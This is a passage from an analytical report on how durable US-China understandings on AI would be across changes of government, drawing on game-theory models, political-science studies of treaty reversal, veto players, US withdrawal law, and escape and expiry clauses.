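- *P*, the punishment, goes to each when both cheat.
- *S*, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a state that complies while the other cheats.

*T* is the largest, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. Let the discount factor δ be how much a state values the next round relative to this one, and let *q* be the chance in each round that a faction opposed to the agreement takes over. Each state complies until the other cheats or has such a takeover, after which both cheat permanently. The model also assumes that a state sees a takeover in the other before making its next move, so it never complies alone after one.

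Compared with permanent mutual cheating, a state that cheats first gains *T* − *P* once. A state that complies gains *R* − *P* in every round until the agreement ends, which is worth (*R* − *P*) / (1 − δ(1 − *q*)) in total. Complying is at least as good when

δ × (1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

Suppose *T* is 10, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, which might describe an agreement to forgo a large military advantage. The right-hand side is then 7/9, or 0.78, so a discount factor of 0.9 satisfies the condition when there is no risk of reversal. With a 15 per cent risk per round, the left-hand side falls to 0.765 and each state does better by cheating at once, even though both governments still have the aims they had when they signed. If reversal requires two independent institutions, the left-hand side is 0.88, which is high enough to sustain cooperation.

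The condition omits *S* because it assumes that states see reversals in time to avoid complying alone. If the payoffs change to 5 for *T*, 3 for *R*, 1 for *P* and −10 for *S*, and the risk stays at 15 per cent, the condition now holds easily because its right-hand side is only 0.5. But if a state learns of a reversal only after complying alone for a round, complying is worth just 0.2 more than permanent mutual cheating. Cheating first is worth 3.4 more than permanent mutual cheating, so the agreement collapses.

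The original assumption fits a president who renounces an agreement in an inauguration day speech, but not a new defence secretary who quietly restarts a banned AI project. The restart would do more damage, and foreign governments can observe a training run much less easily than an election.

The model's permanent punishment is harsher than what states usually do. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued that states can withhold cooperation from the leader who cheated and restore it once someone else takes over. This gives voters a reason to remove leaders who break promises, and leaders a reason to keep their promises. The threat works less well against a candidate who openly campaigned against the agreement and won.

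### What happened when governments changed hands

Two statistical studies tested whether political turnover ends or weakens international commitments. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. A new leader often relies on the same supporters as the last one, so they collected new data to identify leaders who came to power with support from different domestic interests. They then looked at whether states abandoned alliances before the scheduled end date.

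A change in a government's supporting coalition was associated with early termination of commitments in non-democracies, but had no effect on the probability of termination in democracies. This counts against the common view that elected governments are less reliable partners because their leaders change so often.

Democratic institutions may explain the result by restraining new leaders, as Leeds and colleagues conclude. Democracies may also choose their obligations more carefully. Their alliances with one another more often promise consultation than automatic military help, and a new government has less reason to leave an alliance that requires little. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *No False Promises*, set out two rival views of whether leaders sign agreements they expect their own government to break. In the first, leaders sign anyway to profit from the false promise. In the second,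 the fear of default keeps them from signing. If the second view is right, the survival of existing agreements overstates how well institutions would protect a harder promise.

An alliance is also a poor model for an understanding between rivals. Many politicians in both parties may want to keep an ally, but few in Washington would initially defend a promise to Beijing. The finding on non-democracies still matters for China, though. Xi has led the country since 2012, so foreign governments have had little recent chance to see how a change of coalition affects Chinese commitments. He is 73, and an AI agreement meant to last for decades would have to remain in force under his successor.

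Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, studied compliance by states that remained bound. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, a country undertakes not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as trade. Countries that accept this obligation may differ from those that don't, and might have kept their payments open anyway. Grieco and colleagues therefore used a search algorithm to match countries that had accepted it with the most similar group that had not. Matching can only balance characteristics that researchers have measured, so other differences between the two groups may still explain part of the gap in how open they kept their payments.

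Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement bars members from restricting current-account payments without the Fund's approval. "When Preferences and Commitments Collide" (2009) found that when a government moved from right to left, this commitment constrained it less but still had a significant effect. A change of party therefore seems to weaken some commitments without ending them. But Article VIII is a specific obligation, and the IMF monitors its members' policies. Promises as vague as the US-China understandings on AI constrain a new government less.

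### Veto players

Some political scientists think that divided government makes a country's promises last longer because it has more veto players, meaning people or institutions whose consent is needed to change a policy. It is hard for a state with several veto players to abandon a policy it has adopted.

Peter Cowhey made an early version of the argument in *Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitments* (1993), which compared the United States with Japan. He argued that the American division of powers made a policy of international cooperation hard to adopt but also hard to reverse, and that foreign governments could follow American decisions because the political system was open. Japan's electoral system rewarded politicians for serving narrow interests, and outsiders found the Japanese government's decisions harder to follow, so Japan's promises to cooperate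 were less convincing.

In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin extended the argument to legislatures. A parliament that is involved from the start shows foreigners what it will accept and is then more likely to pass the laws an agreement needs. Part of her evidence was that European countries with strong parliamentary oversight of European policy tended to put single market rules into national law more reliably. Danish ministers, for example, must clear their negotiating positions with a parliamentary committee before bargaining in Brussels. Denmark also has an unusually effective civil service, so parliament may deserve only some of the credit. But the argument also fits the Agreed Framework with North Korea, which Congress had no part in making and then underfunded.

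George Tsebelis gave the theory its general form in articles and in *Veto Players* (2002), arguing that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players rises and as their views grow further apart. As a hypothetical example, American policy towards China on AI could be placed on a line from 0, total confrontation, to 100, full cooperation. An agreement sits at 50, the Senate's ideal point is 30 and the president's is 70, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The Senate would accept a move to anywhere between 10 and 50, and the president to anywhere between 50 and 90, so no change suits both and the agreement stays.

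If a new president has an ideal point of 35, both the president and the Senate prefer anything between 20 and 50 to the agreement. Policy can then move a long way towards confrontation, even though there are still two veto players. A counterpart therefore needs to know whether one election could align the veto players, as well as how many there are.

The theory's main weakness, when applied to American promises, is that joining an agreement and leaving it can require different people's consent. How long an agreement lasts depends on how many veto players can block withdrawal. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted thirty years, through six presidents, until George W. Bush withdrew from it on his own authority.

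Veto players also make agreements harder to reach. If two independent institutions would each accept a proposed agreement with probability 0.5, the chance that both accept is 0.25. In 1996, President Bill Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, and the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. Updating an agreement would be hard for the same reason. This is a particular problem for AI, because a limit on the computing power used in training could become obsolete as developers learn to train more capable models with less of it.

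Presidents who expect to lose a Senate vote can choose a form of agreement that doesn't need one. On the last day of the Paris climate talks in 2015, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a clause about cutting emissions, partly to avoid a binding obligation that might have required the Senate's approval. That let President Barack Obama join without the Senate, but it also meant that no other institution had a formal say when his successor wanted to leave. So a country with many veto players may end up with a few durable treaties and a larger number of promises that depend on one person.

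### Four American reversals

The recent American record consists mostly of promises of that second kind.

| Commitment | Adopted | Reversed | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | July 2015, Obama | May 2018, Trump | Nothing; talks on a revival failed |
| Paris climate agreement | Joined September 2016, Obama | Exit announced June 2017, Trump | Biden rejoined in 2021; Trump left again in 2026 |
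| Executive order on AI | October 2023, Biden | January 2025, Trump | Voluntary model testing, June 2026 |
| Geneva AI channel | May 2024, Biden | Lapsed after January 2025 | A new dialogue, September 2026 |

The Iran deal is the clearest case of a type shift, because the next government's allies announced it in advance. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Later that year majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal, but they were too small to stop it. Iran then accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to them. Trump withdrew anyway and restored American sanctions.

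Signing may still have been reasonable for Iran, because the sanctions relief came early and Iran could resume most of the activities it had given up, as it began to do in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, when the deal's limit was 3.67 per cent. The deal included an automatic penalty, but it could fall only on Iran. As Patell and Guest describe it, a participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Britain, France and Germany triggered this penalty, and it took effect in September 2025. Iran had no comparable way to punish Washington for leaving.

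The withdrawal also damaged the next negotiation. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw again, but American negotiators said they couldn't give one. Other disputes also hindered agreement, including one over inspectors' questions about Iran's past nuclear work, so it is hard to say whether a guarantee would have saved the talks.

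American climate policy has moved back and forth. Trump announced his first exit from the Paris agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Under Biden, the United States rejoined 107 days after leaving. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. No other country followed the United States out the first time, which suggests that an agreement with many members can survive one member's reversals. A bilateral AI agreement would have no other members to sustain it if one side left.

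Biden's AI order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. The order was domestic and promised nothing to foreign governments, but an international promise to report AI accidents would depend on a similar domestic rule. Developers now give the government part of the access the order required, but voluntarily, through CAISI and the June 2026 testing scheme.

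Of the four, the Geneva channel had the least to keep it going. According to Asia Society, the State Department's special-envoy position for critical and emerging technology disappeared along with it. Its analysts point out that many top officials at American agencies change every four years. A new administration can end a channel like this without deciding to, by not replacing the people who ran it.

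Trump or his administration was responsible for the reversals in all four cases, so they may be evidence about one politician as much as about American institutions. None of the four commitments had the Senate's approval, so they can't show how a ratified AI treaty would fare. Some policies have also survived a change of the president's party. Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, and Trump kept the framework of Biden's chip controls while loosening parts of it. Beijing may reasonably conclude that American pressure on China lasts longer than American cooperation with it.

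Commitments can also fail while the same leader stays in power. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, with Xi still in power, American officials were saying that China was violating it. Xi may never have meant to comply for long, or he may have lost interest once Trump's trade war had damaged relations. Some Chinese hacking had also moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, which may have contributed.

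### The return of human control

The AI principle of human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima returned in a broader form in Shenzhen under Trump, a president from the opposing party. AsiaOne reported that Bessent counted the Shenzhen understanding among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip. He also said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it.

The Lima agreement probably did not bind Trump strongly. His administration presented the Shenzhen understanding as its own achievement, and there is no public sign that American officials felt obliged to renew what Biden had agreed. More likely, they renewed it because the two parties differ little on human control of weapons. In 2012, under Obama, the Defense Department adopted a policy requiring human judgement over the use of autonomous weapons. It kept the policy through Trump's first term and updated it under Biden.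 In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 Congress included a similar principle in the annual defence law. Commanders also have their own reasons to want weapons that act only on orders.

If that is right, *p* is low for this promise because a new president is unlikely to have different aims, and the promise needs little protection by veto players. A counterpart can put more trust in a principle that both parties have adopted separately than in one that a single president has repeated many times. But the counterpart can't extend that trust to AI agreements in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on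 safety.

The incident channel is more vulnerable to a change of administration than the principle of human control, because it needs staff, money and information from companies. A new administration could let any of these lapse, as happened to the Geneva channel. The incident channel could run into trouble earlier if the wider truce between the two countries breaks down. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), the day after the summit analysts already saw shifting politics in Washington, the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the truce.

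The part of the Shenzhen understanding that goes beyond nuclear weapons has not yet been through a change of president either. The first is due in January 2029, when Trump's successor takes office.

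## Which legal forms bind the next faction in power

None of the US-China AI understandings of 2026 appears to be legally binding, so Trump's successor could abandon them all on inauguration day without asking Congress or notifying China. American law offers stronger forms, but they differ much more in whose consent a president needs to make a promise than in whose consent a later president needs to end it.

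### Four ways to make a promise

A joint statement is a political promise with no legal force. In American law, the word "treaty" covers only agreements that two-thirds of the senators present have approved. An executive agreement is also binding, but a president can conclude it without that vote. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and others rest on the approval of both houses of Congress, as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did in 1993.

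| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it | How fast | Domestic law that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | The president | The president | At once | None |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | The president | After any notice the text requires | Orders and rules, which a president can revoke |
| Agreement approved by both houses | The president and a majority in each house, often with 60 senators to end debate | Probably the president alone, but lawyers disagree | After any notice the text requires | The statute that approved it, unless its own terms lapse |
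| Senate-approved treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators present | In practice, the president alone | After any notice the text requires, often six or twelve months | Any statutes Congress passed to carry it out |

International law treats the three binding forms alike, so China could object to a broken executive agreement as strongly as to a broken treaty.

A 1961 arms control law limits the president's choice of form. It bars the executive from accepting an obligation that limits American armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with legislation from Congress. A binding promise to keep humans involved in all major military operations might well fall under this law. A political statement does not, because it creates no obligation, and this gives presidents a reason to keep promises about military AI informal.

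### Hathaway's case for asking both houses

In *Treaties' End*, the legal scholar Hathaway (2008) argued that agreements approved by both houses of Congress are more reliable than treaties, even though treaties are harder to approve.

Hathaway argues in part that the two-thirds rule blocks agreements most Americans would support. Senators from states with about 8 per cent of the population could stop a treaty. When Hathaway wrote, 48 treaties were waiting in the Senate, the oldest since 1949, and only five other countries required a legislative supermajority. Presidents who expect the Senate to reject an agreement may never negotiate it, and nobody can count those cases.

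The first argument for reliability is that courts cannot enforce some treaties until Congress passes a separate law to carry them out. If Congress never does, the United States is still bound by the treaty but lacks the domestic law it needs to comply. An agreement approved by both houses is itself a federal statute, and the act approving it can also change any other laws that need changing.

If a treaty obliged Washington to warn Beijing of a serious AI incident within 48 hours, the treaty alone would probably not give AI companies an enforceable duty to report incidents to the government. It also could not fund an office to handle the warnings, because only Congress can appropriate money. A single act of Congress could approve the agreement, require companies to report and fund the office.

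Hathaway also argued that the case for giving Congress a say in withdrawal is much stronger when Congress approved the agreement by statute, because a president can't repeal a statute by writing to a foreign government. She accepted that the law was unsettled.

The executive branch rejects that conclusion. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on their powers, found that Trump could leave NAFTA without further legislation. According to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*, the office reasoned that Congress had approved NAFTA without limiting the president's authority to withdraw. The opinion, Office of Legal Counsel (2018), adds that Congress allowed its fast procedure only for trade agreements that permitted termination "upon due notice". Courts don't have to follow the office's opinions, and Trump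 never tested this one because a new agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020.

That reply weakens Hathaway's claim about exit more than her claim about domestic law. A president who left an AI agreement would still have to enforce a statute requiring companies to report accidents, unless Congress had written the statute to lapse with the agreement. The government would still learn about accidents, but it would not have to tell China.

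In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, and attributed the difference to the political effort needed to get the Senate's consent. According to Koremenos (2019), Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's published list. That measure is broad, since an agreement can leave the list because it has expired or because a better one has replaced it. It also doesn't capture compliance, since a government can ignore an agreement for decades while it stays on the list. Still, the result is evidence against Hathaway's expectation that treaties would be less reliable than executive agreements.

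### Goldwater v. Carter

The Constitution specifies how the United States makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. In the nineteenth century, Congress and the president usually shared the decision to withdraw. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents began to act alone in 1899, and this became the norm over the following century.

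The main legal challenge came after President Jimmy Carter decided to recognise the government in Beijing and end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either party to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the legislature's approval. A district court agreed with them, but an appeals court sided with Carter.

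On 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss *Goldwater v. Carter*, without ruling on whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. William Rehnquist and three other justices thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one that the president and Congress must settle between themselves. Lewis Powell disagreed, but thought the case had come too early because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter. Thurgood Marshall supported dismissal without giving reasons. Two justices wanted to hear full argument, and William Brennan would have ruled for Carter because the Constitution lets presidents recognise foreign governments.

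The case therefore left presidents free to end treaties alone without establishing that they have the authority to do so. In practice, the effect has been almost the same. Trump withdrew from five Senate-approved treaties in his first term without asking the Senate, according to *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, an Executive Functions article by Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Biden withdrew from at least one, a tax treaty with Hungary.

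Powell also wrote that if Congress formally opposed a withdrawal, the Court would have a duty to resolve the conflict.

### Laws against leaving

In 2019, Congress passed a law on withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its 34 members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty required members to give six months' notice before leaving. The law required the administration to notify congressional committees at least 120 days before giving that notice.

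Trump disregarded the waiting period that Congress had set by law for leaving the Open Skies Treaty. On 22 May 2020 his Secretaries of State and Defense told Congress that the United States was leaving and that the notice would go out immediately. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) defended this by arguing that the president alone has the power to leave treaties. Presidents had long claimed that they could leave treaties when Congress was silent, but the executive branch now claimed that they could do so even when Congress had passed a law to restrain them. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2020) noted that earlier withdrawals had involved no such direct clash between the branches.

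If the Trump administration had observed the 120-day waiting period from 22 May, it could have sent the notice on 19 September 2020 and left the treaty on 19 March 2021. Joe Biden, who had criticised the withdrawal, was president by then and could have cancelled the notice before it took effect. Instead, the United States had left by 22 November 2020. Rejoining might have required another two-thirds vote, and Biden decided against it in 2021. Russia also left that year. Congress took no formal action against Trump's withdrawal.

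Congress made a stronger attempt in December 2023. Section 1250A of that year's defence law forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. It bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to notify two congressional committees at least 180 days ahead. The treaty itself requires a further year's notice. The Congressional Research Service believes this is the first American statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty.

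A president who defied the law would rely on the Open Skies opinion, which the Justice Department has not withdrawn. The courts might disagree. Under their usual test, a president can defy a statute only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone, and Congress's long history of taking part in withdrawals is evidence against that. The Supreme Court also held in 2012, in a dispute about passports, that judges can decide whether a foreign policy statute invades the president's powers, so they are less likely to dismiss the matter as a political question again.

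The harder problem is finding somebody who can sue. A plaintiff must have suffered a particular injury, but the loss of an alliance affects everyone. A court would be more likely to hear a lawsuit from the House or the Senate than from individual members, but Congress cut a provision that would have authorised such a lawsuit before passing the law. Goldsmith doubts that the Supreme Court would accept the executive branch's whole theory, but he predicted that Trump would probably get away with leaving NATO because the courts might never decide the case.

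Congress could attach a similar prohibition to an AI agreement and keep the authority to sue. The legal outcome would be uncertain, but a president would have to openly break a statute to leave, which is harder than sending a letter. Passing such a law would be politically difficult. Congress protected NATO because both parties wanted to stay in it, and no understanding with China has comparable bipartisan support.

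### Why an easy exit can help

If prohibitions are unreliable, how well a treaty binds the next faction depends largely on its withdrawal clause. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) found that these clauses vary widely, although most lawyers had dismissed them as standard wording. Some let a state leave at any time. Others forbid withdrawal for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. The most common kind requires advance notice, and sometimes also requires that the treaty has been in force for a certain period.

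Under most withdrawal clauses, a state can leave without giving reasons. Arms control treaties are stricter in form, since a state must usually declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". But the withdrawing state decides whether they have, so in practice it has to do little more than give an explanation.

Helfer argued that an easy exit can persuade states to accept deeper obligations. Suppose a state would gain 4 from a limit on AI training if all went well, but lose 20 if the limit blocked something vital. The state puts the chance of the bad outcome at one in five. If it could never leave, the agreement would be worth (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 20), or −0.8, so it would refuse to sign. If it could leave after losing only 5, the agreement would be worth (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 5), or 2.2, so it would sign. This is especially relevant to AI because nobody knows how much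 a limit agreed today will harm a state in three years.

An easy exit gives the other side less reason to invest in the agreement. If inspection equipment cost China 3 and repaid 1 a year, it would be worth buying only for an agreement likely to last more than three years. States may also threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Negotiators have to balance the two effects, and Helfer offered no formula for doing so.

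Helfer also distinguished between leaving an agreement and cheating on it. A state that leaves does so publicly and lawfully, and others have time to respond. This is valuable where one faction might replace another, because an opponent of the agreement who takes office and can leave on six months' notice has less reason to restart a banned project in secret. A withdrawal clause can't stop an opponent who would rather cheat while the other side stays bound.

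A useful notice period would be at least as long as China would need to restore whatever protection it had given up. Six months was short for missile defence, where new systems took many years to build, but in AI it may cover an entire generation of models. A long notice period also moves some decisions past an election. With a year's notice, a president who tried to withdraw in the last year of a term would pass the final decision to a successor, as the Open Skies law would have done.

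### Ratification in Beijing

On paper, a Chinese leader needs the legislature's consent to abandon a ratified treaty, while an American president apparently does not. China follows the same procedure to leave or amend an agreement as it used to conclude it. Under its constitution and a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Foreign Ministry manages the process. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the legislature, must approve political treaties, boundary treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself, and ministries can sign agreements within their own fields.

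In China, the need for consent from the National People's Congress Standing Committee adds little protection against a treaty's reversal, because the Communist Party has authority over foreign policy. A 2023 law places foreign affairs under the party's centralised leadership, and Xi Jinping chairs the party commission that directs them. There is no well-known case of the Standing Committee rejecting a treaty that the leadership wanted.

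Party authority does add control over the armed forces, which ratification can't provide. The armed forces answer to a military commission that Xi also chairs, not to the State Council. For an agreement on military AI, an order from that commission would matter more than a vote in the legislature. American negotiators might reasonably care less about whether China ratifies the agreement than about whether the commission has ordered commanders to comply, though such orders would be much harder to check.

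Formal treaties have not always constrained the Chinese government. China and Britain registered their 1984 declaration on Hong Kong with the United Nations as a treaty. In 2017 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed it as a historical document with no practical significance.

### Where the 2026 understandings stand

The September promises rank slightly below a joint statement, because each government published its own text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, in which the two countries "established" the AI dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the incident channel. The trade side of the summit was further along, since the presidents had chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in May and both were operating by September. A charter for the incident channel would not bind Trump's successor, but it would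 at least establish the channel's membership and define its task.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which has no published text, ranks lower still. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications would rank higher than either if the two governments sign it, because they would share a single text. The Paris Call is also only a political promise.

The US defence law of December 2024 supports part of what the presidents have said about nuclear weapons. It declares it to be US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" are required to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a declaration is weak law because it forbids nothing specific, sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. In 2023 members of Congress proposed a stronger bill that would have barred spending on any system able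 to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. Still, the declaration would outlast Trump, because only Congress can repeal it, and it does not depend on China's consent.

US law constrains military AI less outside nuclear weapons. The requirement for human judgement over autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any change, but does not let Congress veto it. If Congress required the department to notify the public too, Chinese officials would also learn of any change.

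No federal statute appears to require AI companies to report the accidents that the incident channel is meant to cover. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days. That duty doesn't depend on who is president, but the reports go to the state rather than to federal officials, and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. A federal reporting law would probably strengthen the channel more than a signed agreement with China would, because officials can only pass on warnings they receive.

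### Form or support

Treaties may last longer simply because presidents send the Senate only agreements that already have broad support. Suppose widely supported agreements face a 3 per cent chance of reversal each year and narrowly supported ones face 15 per cent. If the Senate approves only the first group and presidents make the rest alone, 74 per cent of treaties will last ten years, compared with 20 per cent of the other agreements. Treaties would look nearly four times as durable even though the legal form has no effect in this example. Nyarko's statistical controls reduce this problem, but no control fully captures how much politicians wanted an agreement.

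Two agreements from one summit illustrate how much continuing support can matter. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an executive agreement on preventing incidents between their navies at sea, and the next day they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty had almost unanimous support in the Senate, but it ended when George W. Bush withdrew. The naval agreement was still in force after fifty years, although either side can end it on six months' notice. Both navies found it useful, and no American faction had much to gain from ending it. Many Republicans, however, had wanted missile defences since the 1980s. This is only one pair of agreements, and their obligations were very different.

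Legal form probably has some effect of its own. A notice period delays a reversal regardless of what politicians think, and a statute stays in force until Congress changes it. But neither creates support for an agreement that lacks it, so Beijing would gain little by persuading Trump to call the incident channel a treaty.

A foreign government might learn whether a president expects an agreement to outlast him by asking him to submit it to Congress. A president who expects it to last loses less by agreeing to a vote than one who expects his own party to reject it. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, since presidents also avoid Congress to save time. A lost vote could also end an arrangement that would have worked well enough without one.

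## Treaty terms that tolerate inconsistent parties

Negotiators can decide what an agreement requires when a party breaks it. Many breaches by a divided government are not part of a plan to cheat. For example, an agency misses a deadline, or a leader gives in to a domestic lobby for a few months and then returns to compliance. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not last long if every such lapse ended it.

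### How many breaches to overlook

In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), the political scientists Downs and Rocke argue that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade agreement of the post-war decades, had weak enforcement because governments could not predict when domestic industries' demands for protection would become irresistible. Every government expected to give in at some point, so none wanted penalties harsh enough to turn each lapse into a trade war. On this view, weak enforcement may be the best that governments under such pressure can do.

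Suppose a party that intends to comply accidentally breaches an agreement in 10 per cent of periods, and the other side can see breaches but not the reasons for them. If the other side ends the agreement at the first breach, cooperation lasts 10 periods on average. If it waits for two breaches in a row, cooperation lasts 110 periods on average, but a party that cheats deliberately can breach every other period and go unpunished unless it also commits an accidental breach in between. Counting breaches over a longer stretch works better. If the parties review compliance every ten periods and act only on three or more breaches, an honest party fails about 7 per cent of reviews.

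| When the other side acts | Average time before accidents end the agreement | What a cheat can get away with |
|---|---|---|
| At the first breach | 10 periods | Nothing |
| After two breaches in a row | 110 periods | A breach every other period |
| After three breaches in a ten-period review | About 140 periods | Two breaches per review |

The review rule tolerates honest mistakes slightly better than the two-in-a-row rule and gives a cheating party much less room to break the terms. That party can still choose when to commit its two breaches, which matters if a single breach could do great harm.

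The other side can also suspend cooperation temporarily instead of ending it. The suspension has to be longer when cheating is more tempting. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension was enough to support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even a permanent one could not support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

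The longer the suspension after each breach, the less time an agreement spends in force when breaches happen by accident. If accidental breaches occur in 10 per cent of the periods when the agreement is in force, an agreement with two-period suspensions is in force for an average of 10 periods out of every 12, and one with ten-period suspensions for only half the time. Governments that expect domestic trouble therefore prefer short suspensions, and have to accept agreements with weaker obligations in return.

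### Escape clauses and their price

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions without leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argued that such clauses handle domestic pressure better than tolerated cheating does. In their model, a shock hits each country's politics in every period, and neither government can foresee its own shocks or the other's. A government under unusual pressure openly breaks the rule, accepts an agreed penalty and complies again in the next period. The other side doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself later.

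The penalty for suspending a duty has to be high enough to deter routine suspensions but low enough that a government would rather accept it than abandon the agreement. Suppose that suspending a duty to report AI incidents is usually worth 1 a month to a government but is worth 10 in one month out of ten, and that the government would lose 8 by abandoning the agreement. If the penalty is 4, the government suspends the duty only in the months when doing so is worth 10, but if the penalty is 0.5, it suspends the duty every month. If the penalty is 9, the government does better in a month worth 10 to abandon the agreement than to accept the penalty.

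Under GATT, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt, usually by lowering another barrier, or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments also had less demanding options, such as complaints that foreign firms were selling below cost, which economists have called a poor man's escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner expect governments to use these options more often. They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since a government haggles less over terms it can occasionally suspend. Biffi and Winkler found some support for this in trade negotiations, where negotiators facing volatile politics at home built in protections against a later backlash.

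Only the government that invokes the clause really knows how much pressure it is under, and *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) includes this problem in its model. Making the clause burdensome to invoke helps because a government that is exaggerating will be less willing to accept the burden. In a divided government, it also matters who bears that burden. In a trade complaint, the firms that want protection bear part of it because they have to assemble evidence of injury. An AI agreement could similarly require the head of the agency that wants to withhold a report to sign the request and brief the president on it. Otherwise an intelligence agency could use the clause freely while the Treasury's negotiators bore the damage.

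An escape clause suits a duty to report much better than a limit on what laboratories may build. A country can remove a tariff after six months and undo most of the harm, but it can't untrain a model and may be unable to recover one that has leaked. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no escape clause, and a six-month suspension of missile limits would have raised the same problem.

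### Agreements that expire

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos has argued that states unsure how an agreement will turn out can accept it for a fixed term and renegotiate once they know more. Her main example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some states without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, were reluctant to renounce them permanently under an untried treaty. The treaty therefore ran for 25 years from 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

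Rosendorff and Milner suspect that expiry dates and planned renegotiation have greater drawbacks than escape clauses, since they reopen the whole bargain. A fixed term also makes an agreement easier to end, because opponents only have to prevent its renewal. The US-China science agreement of 1979 offers mixed evidence on this point. The two governments usually renewed it for five years at a time, but after 2023 the United States granted only short extensions. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and that December the governments signed a narrower version. The expiry date gave American critics an opportunity to end the agreement, but it also let them revise it instead.

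In an AI agreement, the parts that become outdated fastest could expire while the rest continues. The US and Chinese governments might keep the incident channel open indefinitely and attach a list of reportable events that is due for replacement every six months. The old list would stay in force until they agreed on a new one, so a missed meeting would leave them with an outdated list rather than none. Expiry dates could also allow for changes of government. A two-year agreement signed in November 2026 would expire between an American election and an inauguration, when nobody in Washington has much authority to renew it. An expiry date in autumn 2029 would give the next administration several months to appoint people and decide what it wants.

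### The commission and the Siberian radar

Tolerating a breach is safer when the parties have a way to find out why it happened. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 set up a Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose, and American and Soviet delegations met there in private every spring and autumn. Either side could raise a suspicion, the other could explain itself or quietly stop, and the commission did not rule on who was right.

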